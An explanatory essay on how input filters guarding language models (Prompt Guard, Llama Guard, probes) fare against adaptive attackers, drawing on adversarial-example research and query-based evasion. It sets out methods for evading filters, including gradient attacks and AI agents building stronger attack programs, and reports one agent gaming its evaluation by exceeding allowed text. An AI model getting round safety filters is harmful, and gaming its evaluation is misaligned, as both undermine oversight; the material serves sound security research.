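# Can a small input filter survive an attacker who can query it adaptively?

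## What is an input filter, and what makes an attack on it adaptive?

An input filter is a classifier that scores an input before a larger AI model, called the protected model, acts on it, and blocks the input if the score is too high. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, use filters to stop users who want forbidden help and outsiders who plant instructions in web pages or emails that the model will read. Email providers have long screened for spam this way, and have long faced senders who change a few words of a blocked message and send it again. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the first demonstrated attacks on spam filters to 2004.

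### A score and a threshold

A filter consists of a scoring function s, which turns an input x into a number, usually between 0 and 1, and a threshold τ. It blocks x when s(x) > τ. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) writes its filters for Google's language model in this form. Llama Prompt Guard 2 is a small filter that Meta offers for download. In the examples on Meta's documentation page, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, the greeting "Hello, world!" scores 0.001 and a blunt order to ignore earlier instructions scores 1.000. *RAISED* (2026) describes the same filter at work in an agent, a model that uses tools such as a browser or a mailbox on someone's behalf. After every tool call, the filter scores the text the tool returned. If it scores the text below 0.5 for safety, the agent receives a one-line notice in place of the entire text.

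Many inputs fall between those extremes, where the scores of attacks and harmless text overlap. Lowering τ catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless inputs. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the filter blocks, and recall is the share of attacks that it catches. If a service receives 10 million harmless requests a day, a false positive rate of 0.1% blocks 10,000 of them, and a rate of 1% blocks 100,000. If 1,000 attacks arrive on the same day and the filter catches 975 of them at the 1% setting, more than 99% of the blocked inputs are harmless.

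So operators tend to fix the false positive rate first and accept the recall that results. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, the model card for both sizes of the filter, shows how widely that recall can differ between filters with similar AUCs. AUC is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless input. The first Prompt Guard has an AUC of 0.987, and the 86-million-parameter version of its successor has one of 0.998. At a false positive rate of 1%, the old filter caught 21.2% of attacks and the new one 97.5%.

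Anthropic uses stricter settings. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calibrated classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The company's earlier system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations from its own service. That is only 19 conversations, so the estimate is rough. The newer system flagged 0.05% of live traffic. Both systems check the model's replies as well as the inputs. On 10 million requests, these rates amount to 38,000 refusals for the older system and 5,000 for the newer one. Cunningham and colleagues say the older system was hard to deploy because of its higher refusal rate and the amount of computing it needed.

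A filter's false positive rate also depends on the kind of traffic. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 filters on a common benchmark and found that some blocked large amounts of safe content and others let through much of the unsafe content. PolyGuard-8B, the best balanced on users' prompts, missed 9.58% of the unsafe ones and blocked 9.11% of the safe ones, which would mean 911,000 wrongly blocked requests a day at the service above. *Semalith v1.4* (2026) puts the false positive rate of the larger Prompt Guard 2 at 96% on harmless agent tasks, compared with Meta's 1%. Semalith is a rival filter and its developers chose the tests, so the exact figure is somewhat suspect. The problem is known as over-defence, and *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) lists a detector, InjecGuard, designed to reduce it.

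Longer inputs cause more false alarms. Llama Prompt Guard 2 takes at most 512 tokens (word pieces) at a time, and Meta advises developers to cut longer inputs into segments and scan each one. A 10,000-token web page makes 20 segments. If each segment has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, and the errors are independent, the filter flags about 2% of harmless pages of that length.

### The kinds of filter in use, and why operators want them small

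| Kind of filter | Size in parameters | What it scores | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT-type detector | Tens to hundreds of millions | The text, in short windows | Llama Prompt Guard 2 (22M and 86M) |
| Guard model | About 0.5 to 20 billion | The text, often against a list of risks or a written policy | Llama Guard (1B to 12B), ShieldGemma (2B and 9B), Qwen3Guard (0.6B to 8B), gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) |
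| Linear probe | Roughly one weight per activation it reads | The protected model's internal activations | The first stage of Anthropic's newer system |

BERT is an older type of language model that takes in a whole passage and can output a label instead of writing text. The advertised sizes of detectors of this type are smaller than their full parameter counts. According to Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M*, the first Prompt Guard has 192 million parameters beyond the advertised 86 million, in the table that turns word pieces into numbers. The download page for the "22M" model lists 70.8 million parameters in total.

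A guard model is a language model, usually small, that is trained or prompted to serve as a filter. Most return a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe", and some add a risk category or an explanation. *UniGuard* (October 2026) used Llama Guard 3 and two sizes of Qwen3Guard as general-purpose baselines, alongside more specialised models that check an agent's sequence of actions or enforce an operator's written policy. A linear probe is a linear classifier that reads the protected model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes anyway while it processes the input.

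The first reason to keep a filter small is that every request has to wait for it. On an A100, a data-centre GPU, Meta measured 92.4 milliseconds per check for the 86M detector and 19.3 for the 22M one. An agent that makes 30 tool calls and scans each result with the larger detector spends almost three seconds on filtering. Other factors also affect the time. *Semalith v1.4* reports 11.6 milliseconds for a larger filter, with 184 million parameters, but on a different GPU, at reduced numerical precision and with a shorter window. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a filter that uses a small general-purpose model to turn the input into a list of numbers, then applies logistic regression. These two steps take 38 milliseconds, nearly all of it in the first, but the slowest 1% of requests take more than 325 milliseconds to pass through the whole pipeline.

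Checking all traffic with a second language model as capable as the first could double the cost of the service, as Kramár and colleagues point out, whereas a probe adds almost nothing because it uses activations the first model has already computed. Their compromise is a cascade with two thresholds. The system passes inputs that score below the lower threshold, blocks those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. Sending on 8% of inputs gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or the language model alone. Cunningham and colleagues built a similar system in which about 10% of traffic reached the second stage. A cascade also lets the small filter tolerate more false positives, since a false alarm sent to the language model uses some computing time but doesn't by itself cause a refusal.

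Small filters are also easy to update. Meta says developers can fine-tune the first Prompt Guard without a GPU. An operator who finds a new attack can therefore retrain the filter and leave the protected model unchanged.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and the attacker's two conditions

A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to produce something its maker forbids. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material that a model reads, meant to make it act against its user's intent. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by who is working against whom. A user who jailbreaks a model works against its designer, usually to get harmful content, while a prompt injection is a third party's attack on the user, perhaps to get private data or send an email the user never authorised. Injection is possible because language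 models receive instructions and data through the same channel. NIST compares this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Usage varies, and NIST also speaks of direct prompt injection when users themselves override an application's instructions.

The two threats call for somewhat different filters. Llama Prompt Guard 2 flags explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, whether or not the request is harmful. Llama Guard looks for harmful subject matter, and an injected instruction to forward an email contains none. *Semalith v1.4* reports that Llama Guard 3 has an F1 score of about 0.06 out of 1 on one prompt-injection benchmark. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The low score reflects the filter's purpose more than its robustness.

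In both cases the attacker needs an input that scores at or below τ and still has the intended effect on the protected model. Either condition is easy to meet alone. A question about the weather passes any sensible filter but doesn't help the attacker, and a plain request for something forbidden keeps its meaning but gets blocked. Meeting both is harder because a disguise that hides a request from the filter may also prevent the protected model from carrying it out.

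Cunningham and colleagues measured how much accuracy a model loses when an attacker disguises the exchange this way. They took two jailbreaks that break a request into scattered pieces and disguise the reply, and applied them to harmless questions from GPQA Diamond, a hard multiple-choice science test. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without a jailbreak, 32.3% under the first and 49% under the second. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the first jailbreak removed most of the capability an attacker would want. The second reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. Because the two results differed so much, the researchers expect attackers to find disguises that reduce accuracy even less.

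The second condition is thus a matter of degree, and someone has to set the threshold. In Anthropic's red-teaming (organised attempts to break the system to test it), an answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many points on a grading rubric as an unprotected model's answer. Prompt injection can succeed with less from the protected model, since one wrong action can be enough and the attacker doesn't need a long, accurate text.

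An attacker could meet both conditions with little effort by disguising the request in a way that the protected model can undo but the filter cannot. In *TRACE*, simple encodings of the request weakened the filters more than any other type of attack tested.

### What the attacker can see

How an attacker looks for such an input depends on what they can see of the filter. An attacker with white-box access has the filter's weights and can compute gradients, which show how much and in which direction a small change to each part of the input would move the score. An attacker with score access sees the filter's confidence score for each query but not its weights. If a rewording lowers the score from 0.97 to 0.91, the attacker can keep it and build on it, even though the filter blocked both versions. An attacker with decision-only access can't tell those two versions apart, because they learn only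 whether each query was blocked, which is at most one bit of information per query.

An attacker who cannot query the filter, or would rather not draw attention, can instead attack a surrogate, a model that the attacker holds and uses in place of the real filter. The attacker hopes the attack will transfer, meaning that it also succeeds on a model other than the one it was built on. NIST groups mixed cases, such as knowing a filter's architecture but not its weights, as "gray-box".

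NIST calls attacks that use no inside knowledge the most practical, since they need only the interface that ordinary users have. For a commercial chatbot, that usually means decision-only access, though the filter's decision is harder to identify than the definition suggests. A refusal may come from the filter, from a check on the reply or from the protected model's own training, and the user often can't tell which. Someone who plants instructions on a web page may see no response unless they run the same agent themselves and test the page on it.

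But many operators use a filter that anyone can download. All 18 models in *TRACE* and both sizes of Llama Prompt Guard 2 are public. An outsider who correctly guesses which one a service uses can download its weights, and lacks only the threshold and any fine-tuning the operator has added. If the filter is a probe on a closed model, even its weights would be of little use to an outsider, who cannot compute the protected model's activations.

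### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack is one fixed before the filter was known, such as an entry in a benchmark of old jailbreaks. An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted against the particular filter under test. A person can do this by studying the filter and writing around its blind spots, or a program can do it by repeatedly proposing candidates, scoring them and keeping the best. Nasr and colleagues, who got past 12 published defences using both methods, do not count running a general-purpose attack program unchanged as adaptive. Whether an attack is adaptive is also separate from how much access the attacker has, since an attacker who sees only the filter's decisions can still adapt with patience, and a researcher who has the weights may only run an old list of prompts.

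Static tests measure whether a filter stops people who copy known jailbreaks. They overstate how well it stops other attacks, because developers train filters on similar collections of prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models of 1 to 9 billion parameters on 1,445 prompts, of which 145 were newly written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, judged 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B lost only 6.5 points. The new set is small, and its many business and research pretexts may make it harder as well as less familiar, so the gap doesn't prove that the public prompts had leaked into the training data. Still, nobody had adjusted the new prompts to any filter's answers, so accuracy dropped even without an adaptive attack.

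Security engineers decide how much to assume an attacker knows by following a rule from 1883, when August Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) translates the second as a requirement that the system "can be stolen by the enemy without causing trouble". In modern terms, all the security must lie in the key, and the designer should treat everything else as public. Claude Shannon later put it as "the enemy knows the system". Any secret may get out, so a system should have few of them, and they should be easy to replace. A key is much quicker to replace than a cipher machine.

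For a filter, the principle means that a test should assume the attacker knows the filter's type, how its makers trained it and where it sits. The principle fits filters less well than cryptography, because a filter has no real key. Its weights come closest, but replacing them means retraining, and a filter retrained on the same data may well keep many of its blind spots. Every answered query also reveals a little about the weights. This is a good reason to include white-box attacks in a test even when the operator keeps the weights private.

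Nasr and colleagues also assume the attacker has a lot of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence can be broken at all, not how hard that is. In their view, a defence that a cluster of GPUs can break in 24 hours is far less computationally hard to break than a cipher. An operator also has reason to care how hard an attack is, because one that needs 500,000 queries leaves far more time to notice the attacker and close the account than one that needs 50.

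## Can a filter survive an attacker who has its gradients?

Most of the evidence on how defences fare against an attacker with white-box access comes from image classifiers. Around 2013, researchers found that they could change the label a neural network gave an image by altering the image too slightly for anyone to notice. They called such images adversarial examples. Others then built detectors to catch these images before the classifier acted on them, much like an input filter in front of a protected model.

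### How a gradient attack works

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the attack on a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who can change each value by at most ε lowers the score the most by subtracting ε from every value with a positive weight and adding ε to every value with a negative one. Every change lowers the score, so the total shift is ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. With ε = 0.01 and m = 0.1, the shift is about 0.8 for a 28-by-28 greyscale image. A 224-by-224 colour image has about 150,000 values, so the shift is about 150. Random noise of the same size changes the score very little, because its effects mostly cancel out.

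They tested a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. When they changed every pixel by a quarter of its range, in whichever direction increased the model's loss, the error rate rose to 99%, although people could still read the digits.

For small changes to an image, a neural network's gradient acts as a set of weights on the pixels, though these weights differ from image to image. The attacker computes the gradient with backpropagation, the same algorithm developers use to train the network, but changes the pixels instead of the network's weights. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by ε in the direction the gradient indicates. In a single step, it made one digit-reading network misclassify 89.4% of images. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. That explanation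 is now doubtful, since *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks behave less linearly along the attack direction than along a random one.

The gradient is only accurate close to the current image, so stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute it after each one. Projected gradient descent, a widely used version, also pulls the image back whenever a step moves it further from the original than the attacker allows.

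### The Carlini-Wagner objective

Projected gradient descent fixes the size of the change and looks for the most damage. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, looked instead for the smallest change that produces a label t of the attacker's choice. Given an image x, their attack searches for the valid image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

where

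ℓ(x′) = max( (largest Z(x′)ᵢ with i ≠ t) − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ ).

Here Z(x′) stands for the logits, the raw scores that the network computes for each label before it converts them into probabilities.

The first term, the squared distance between the two images, keeps the change small. The loss ℓ is the highest score among the other labels minus the target label's score, so it is negative once the target label scores highest. The constant κ sets how far ahead the target label has to get. Once its lead reaches κ, the loss stops falling, and the search can improve only by making the change smaller. With κ = 0, the image barely crosses into the target class. A larger κ gives an image that the network misclassifies with high confidence and that is more likely to fool other networks too.

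The constant c sets how much weight the attack gives to reaching the target label relative to keeping the change small. If c is too small, the best solution is to leave the image unchanged, and if it is too large, the search makes bigger changes than it needs to reach the target label. Carlini and Wagner found a good value by binary search, with up to 10,000 steps of gradient descent for each value they tried.

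They used logits because when a network is almost certain of a label, a small change to the image hardly moves the probability. For one loss based on probabilities, the average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example, roughly 500,000 times larger. A value of c large enough to start the search is then far too large at the end. Logits change almost linearly between the two images, so one value works throughout. Of the seven losses they compared, the worst gave adversarial examples about three times as far from the original as the best did.

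An input filter has only two outcomes, so the loss simplifies to the filter's logit for the input minus the logit at the threshold τ, with the same floor at −κ.

### How ten detectors failed

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) used this attack against ten detectors from seven recent papers. Three were additional neural networks, and three used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. Two compared statistical distributions, and two blurred the image or added randomness to the network. The test images came from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

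They attacked each detector with up to three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that the detector exists and attacks only the classifier. A perfect-knowledge attacker has the weights of both. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how its developers trained it, but has neither its weights nor the exact training data.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers had reported, even against the zero-knowledge attacker, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack. One detector that had caught 99% of images from older, weaker attacks caught 81% of images from the new one, and had to flag 28% of ordinary images to do so.

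Most detectors that caught attacks by someone unaware of them failed against an attacker who had their gradients. One was a classifier retrained with an extra label for adversarial images. On MNIST, it caught 98.5% of attacks by someone unaware of it, but when Carlini and Wagner attacked the retrained network directly, they succeeded every time. The defence increased the average distance between the original and altered images by only about 10%, from 2.05 to 2.26.

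A separate detector is slightly harder to attack, because the image has to fool two networks at once. Carlini and Wagner dealt with this by merging them into a single function G. If the classifier has N labels, G has N + 1 scores. The first N are the classifier's own logits. The last one, for "adversarial", is

(Z_D(x) + 1) × (largest classifier logit),

where Z_D is the detector's logit, which is positive when the detector flags the image. Say the largest classifier logit is 10. If Z_D is 0.5, the extra score is 15, and "adversarial" wins. If Z_D is −0.5, the extra score is 5, and the classifier's label wins. (The largest logit has to be positive for this to work.) An image to which G gives the attacker's chosen label has therefore fooled the classifier and passed the detector. Those are the two conditions that someone attacking a filtered language model has to meet, here combined in one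 function with a usable gradient. The researchers kept G close to linear so that a single value of c would still work, and then ran their usual attack on it.

| Detector | Images | Share of attacks caught when the attacker was unaware of it | Average distortion, without and with the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with an extra "adversarial" label | MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05 → 2.26 |
| Separate detector network | MNIST | 98% | 2.05 → 2.31 |
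| Detector network on the classifier's hidden layers | CIFAR-10 | 81%, with 28% false positives | 0.169 → 0.227 |
| Randomised network (dropout) | MNIST | 75% | 2.05 → 3.68 |

The detector on the hidden layers is the closest of these to a modern linear probe, since both read internal activations. It raised the distortion an attack needed by 34%, but the altered photographs still looked identical to the originals. Carlini and Wagner found that detectors made from neural networks were the least effective of all, since an attack that can fool one network can usually fool a second as well.

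Other detectors relied on quirks of the dataset. One detector based on principal components separated natural from adversarial MNIST digits very well, because existing attacks had left faint marks in the blank border around each digit. An attacker who leaves the border alone avoids the detector, and the difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border. Another detector estimated how typical an image was of its class, but on CIFAR-10 it rated the adversarial image as more typical than the original 80% of the time.

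The dropout detector did best. It runs the image through the network many times while switching off random parts, and flags the image if the answers vary too much. It still caught 60% of attacks when Carlini and Wagner first attacked it, using a function like G. If they had stopped there, it would have looked fairly robust. They worked out that the measure of variation was based on probabilities, so no value of c suited it, and wrote a new loss that averaged over many randomised copies of the network. The new attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it needed about five times the usual distortion, which was still too little to see. They called this detector the only one they had not completely broken.

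For the limited-knowledge attack, they trained one detector on each half of the training data, attacked one with full access, and tried the resulting images on the other. Against the detector with the extra label, 98% of the images worked, with 4% more distortion than the same kind of attack needed on an unprotected classifier. The rate was 84% for the hidden-layer detector and 90% for dropout, and rose to 98% for both when the attacker accepted somewhat more distortion (28% and 15%, respectively). Keeping the weights secret hardly helped, but this attacker knew the design and had equally good data, which is more than an outsider can count on with a commercial filter.

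*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested combinations of weak detectors and found that they were little harder for an adaptive attacker to evade than each detector alone.

### Gradients that mislead the attacker

Many of these defences had looked strong because the attacks used to test them had poor gradients to follow. An early example was defensive distillation, a way of training a network that had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner explain in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) that distillation inflates the logits, which makes the probabilities so extreme that their gradients all but vanish. When they scaled the logits back down and made two other minor changes, their attack succeeded on 96.4% of images, so distillation had not made the network any harder to fool.

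In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference, all presented as able to withstand an attacker with white-box access. Seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients. The researchers broke six of these seven completely and one partially, under the conditions set in each defence's own paper.

Some defences made the gradient useless by adding an operation with no meaningful slope. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the encoding unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the network's output, but a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. This gradient was slightly wrong at every step, but good enough for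 the attack to succeed over many steps. The network's accuracy under attack fell from a reported 50% to zero. For a stronger version of the defence, combined with adversarial training, accuracy fell from 80% to 30%.

Other defences relied on randomness. One rescaled and padded each image at random, and its developers had considered it computationally impossible to attack all the random choices at once. Athalye and colleagues instead averaged the gradient over random samples, and accuracy dropped from 32.8% to zero. Another group of defences cleaned up the image through a long chain of calculations, which made the gradient vanish or explode. The accuracy of one of these, PixelDefend, fell from a claimed 46% to 9% after the researchers replaced the chain with a simple approximation.

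When misleading gradients cause an attack to fail, the test results often show signs of it. Before anyone broke thermometer encoding, its developers had found that images made to fool another network reduced its accuracy to 67%, while their own white-box attack reduced it only to 80%. A white-box attacker has more information, so it should never do worse. Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of this kind. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that a defence that shows none of them may still depend on bad gradients.

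One method, adversarial training, did hold up. Developers attack the network throughout its training and teach it the correct labels for the resulting images. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy claimed for the best-known version, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could change each pixel by about 3% of its range. This is real robustness, but a filter that was wrong on about half of all attacks would be of limited use against someone who can try repeatedly.

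By 2020 the developers of nearly every new defence were testing it with an adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still circumvented thirteen of these defences, using only well-known tools. One defence, k-winners-take-all, deliberately destroys gradients by keeping only the largest values in each layer, so the network's output jumps when the input changes slightly. Its developers reported 50% accuracy under attack for a version with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

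Several of the thirteen were detectors. "The Odds are Odd" adds noise to an image and rejects it if the logits shift suspiciously. Its developers reported a detection rate of 71.4%. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the usual attacks either leave the image so close to the boundary between classes that noise pushes it back across, or make the network abnormally confident. To avoid both, they altered their image until its logits matched those of an ordinary image from another class. The detector caught 17% of these altered images, and none after they also averaged over the noise.

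Tramèr and colleagues only partly broke another detector, built from adversarially trained networks. They had expected it to resist them, and found only one fault in its developers' test. The attack's loss function favored raising the scores of all the wrong labels, when raising one was enough. With a corrected loss, and at a false positive rate of 5%, one version's accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11% and another's from 55% to 37%. In cases like this, the developers had plenty of computing power but gave the attack the wrong objective.

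### Why very robust detectors are implausible

Each of these results concerns particular defences, so a better detector might still succeed. Tramèr (2021) gave a more general reason for doubt in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. He proved that rejecting a tampered image is closely tied to labelling it correctly, although rejecting it had seemed much easier.

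In his definition, a detector is a classifier that may also refuse to answer. It is robust on an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every other image within ε of x, either gives the correct label or refuses. A classifier without that option must label all of these images correctly to be robust. The theorem applies to any distance metric. If a detector has an error rate of α on ordinary images and a robust error rate of β at distance ε, one can use it to construct a classifier with an error rate of at most α on ordinary images and a robust error rate of at most β at distance ε/2.

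The construction is short. Given a possibly altered image, run the detector and use its label if it gives one. If it refuses, search all the images within ε/2 for one that it accepts, and use the label of that image. (If there is none, guess.)

This works for any image x on which the detector is robust. The attacker moves x by at most ε/2 and the search moves it by at most another ε/2, so by the triangle inequality every image searched is within ε of x. Within that distance the detector gives only correct labels or refusals, so any label the search finds is correct. The search always finds one, because x itself is within ε/2 of the attacked image and the detector accepts it. Error-correcting codes have the same factor of two, since a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

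But nobody could run this classifier in practice, because searching every image within a given distance is intractable for a neural network. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out good detectors. Tramèr's case against them is that his classifier needs no more training data than the detector did, and the evidence suggests that a lack of data limits robust classification more than a lack of computing power does. If so, a claim of very robust detection should be as surprising as a claim of very robust classification at half the distance.

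He applied this check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. One claimed 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 2.9 in Euclidean distance. That implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at a distance of 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Most of the 14 had been tested only against static attacks. Passing the check does not show that a detector is robust. "The Odds are Odd" was one of the two detectors whose claims were modest enough to pass, and Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced its detection rate to zero.

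The theorem applies less directly to text filters. It assumes a distance within which the correct answer stays the same, but adding "not" can turn a harmful request into a harmless one. An attacker can also rewrite the entire prompt. However, an input filter sorts harmful inputs from harmless ones rather than looking for traces of tampering as these detectors did, so it is itself a classifier and faces the harder of the two problems. The best classifier in Tramèr's survey labelled 79% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 1.6% of its range.

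### Why gradients are a poorer guide on text

Pixels suit gradient attacks because they are nearly continuous. A stored image allows only 256 brightness levels, but Carlini and Wagner ignored this limit during the search and rounded each pixel to the nearest level at the end. When rounding made the attack fail, a short search that changed one pixel at a time always fixed it.

A language model reads tokens from a fixed vocabulary and converts each into a long list of numbers. The gradient shows how to shift those numbers to lower a filter's score, but the shifted list usually matches no token, and the nearest real token may be far away. Since the gradient describes only small changes, it can give a very inaccurate estimate of how switching to that token would affect the score.

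Attack programs therefore use the gradient as a rough guide. Some shortlist promising token replacements, then run the model to see which ones help. Others work with continuous blends of tokens and convert these back into text, which loses some of the gain. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 20-token passage has two million possible single replacements and 10¹⁰⁰ possible versions, so any program tries only a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

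Discrete tokens make a text filter harder to attack, but they may not make it more robust. They hide the gradient much as thermometer encoding did, and that defence failed once someone found a good enough approximation of the gradient. A text attacker also has more freedom in one respect, because an altered image has to look like the original, while a prompt may contain obvious gibberish as long as the protected model still acts on it. When a gradient attack on a text filter fails, the filter may be strong or the search program may be weak, and for years it was hard to tell which.

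### AI agents that write better attacks

*Claudini* (2026) shows that the search programs could be improved a lot. The researchers gave AI agents, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a library of more than 30 published attack programs and a script that scored new ones under a fixed computing budget. The agents read the earlier results, wrote a new program, tested it and started again, largely without human help. They worked on the search algorithm and did not write any attack text.

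One target was gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, OpenAI's downloadable guard model with 20 billion parameters. The attacker had white-box access and could use up to 3 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations per attack, which would take about 16 minutes on an A100 GPU at its theoretical top speed and perhaps an hour in practice. The test used 40 harmful requests that the agents had not seen, all on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. The best published program got 47.5% of them past the filter. The best program from the agents got 80% past it, and a separate run produced one that reached 75%.

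Of the 40 requests, 19 got through with the published program, and 32 and 30 with the new ones. With a sample this small, the true rate behind the 80% could be between about 65% and 90%. The researchers also chose each run's best program by its results on these same requests, which slightly inflates the figures. Neither problem is big enough to explain the gap. The test covers only one of the attacker's two conditions, since it did not check whether a protected model would act on the requests that got through.

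The agents did this mostly by combining parts of published programs and tuning the settings. Their few new ideas were mainly ways to escape when the search got stuck. In a related test on a smaller model, an agent that started with only one published program did far worse than one that had the whole library. In one run, the agent began to cheat after about 95 versions, for instance by giving itself more text to work with than the rules allowed. This improved its score in development but didn't help on new requests.

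Programs that agents developed on three unrelated models also worked on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a language model trained to resist prompt injection. The best of them succeeded in all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best published program after tuning. So the agents had found generally better ways to search, not just quirks of one filter.

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. *Claudini* weakens that claim but doesn't quite refute it, because the agents automated the search while people still chose its goal. A badly chosen goal had spoiled many of the developers' own tests in 2020. The *Claudini* researchers consider their result a lower bound on what agents can do, partly because their agents could only try complete attacks and couldn't test an idea partway.

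All of these programs need the target's gradients, so if the operator keeps the weights private, the attacker can only query the filter and use surrogate models. But the limited-knowledge tests of 2017 suggest that a sufficiently similar surrogate can be almost as useful to the attacker as the filter itself.

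## How much can an attacker learn from queries alone?

Even if an operator keeps a filter's weights private, every query reveals something about the filter, because users can usually see whether their input went through. Spammers could exploit this long before language models existed, by opening an account with an email provider, sending it test messages and seeing which ones reached the inbox. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, worked out how many tests a spammer needs to get past the filter.

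### The reverse-engineering problem

A spammer doesn't need to reconstruct the filter. One message that gets through and still sells the product is enough, and Lowd and Meek built their definition around that. A message x is a list of n features, such as which words it contains. A classifier c gives it the label 1 (blocked) or 0 (allowed). The attacker starts with one blocked message and one allowed message, and can query c on any others. A cost function a(x) measures how much worse x is for the attacker than the message they would ideally send. The attacker's task is to

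minimise a(x) subject to c(x) = 0.

The simplest way to measure how much an attacker changes a message is to count the words added or removed. A more general measure gives each feature its own weight, so removing the product's name can count for more than removing "now". Lowd and Meek call a type of filter learnable if the number of queries needed to find the least-changed message that passes grows only polynomially with the number of features and the length of the filter's description. If finding that message is too hard, the attacker can settle for one with at most k times as much change.

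Some filters are not learnable. If a filter allows only two messages and the attacker already has one, they can find the other only by brute force, which takes exponentially many queries. But most spam filters of the time were linear, with one weight for each word.

Lowd and Meek proved that when a linear filter's features are continuous, an attacker can evade it at a cost as close to the minimum as they like. The lowest-cost change alters only the feature with the largest weight relative to its cost. To find that feature, the attacker starts with a message just below the threshold and changes one feature at a time until the verdict flips. The smaller the change needed, the larger the feature's weight. Each search is short because the attacker can double the change until the verdict flips, then halve the interval containing the threshold with each query.

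Words are harder to probe because a message either contains a word or doesn't, so the attacker can't vary it gradually. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a particular word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. But the attacker doesn't need to know this for every word. If all changes count equally, they can always find a message the filter allows using at most twice the minimum number of changes.

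The method starts from the allowed message and treats it as the ideal spam with many changes. The attacker undoes a change, or replaces any two changes with a single one, whenever the message would still get through. They stop when neither step works.

To see why this is good enough, suppose the best message has m changes and the attacker is stuck with more than 2m. Let D be the amount by which the ideal spam exceeds the threshold. The m changes lower the total by at least D, so the best of them is worth at least D/m. If the attacker undoes any one of their own changes, the filter blocks the message, so the remaining changes are together worth less than D. There are at least 2m of these, which makes at least m pairs, so some pair is worth less than D/m. The attacker could have replaced that pair with the single best change, and so wasn't stuck after all. (The full proof also deals with changes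 that the two messages have in common.)

### A toy word filter

Suppose a filter gives each word a score and blocks any message whose scores add up to more than 4. The spam contains "pills" (+4), "free" (+3), "order" (+2) and "now" (+1), totaling 10. A harmless message contains "meeting" (−3), "Tuesday" (−2), "agenda" (−2) and "thanks" (−1), totaling −8. The spammer knows both messages but doesn't know the scores or the threshold.

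They can turn the harmless message into the spam one word at a time:

| Step | Change | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Harmless message | −8 | Allowed |
| 1 | Remove "thanks" | −7 | Allowed |
| 2 | Remove "agenda" | −5 | Allowed |
| 3 | Remove "Tuesday" | −3 | Allowed |
| 4 | Remove "meeting" | 0 | Allowed |
| 5 | Add "now" | 1 | Allowed |
| 6 | Add "order" | 3 | Allowed |
| 7 | Add "free" | 6 | Blocked |
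| 8 | Add "pills" | 10 | Blocked |

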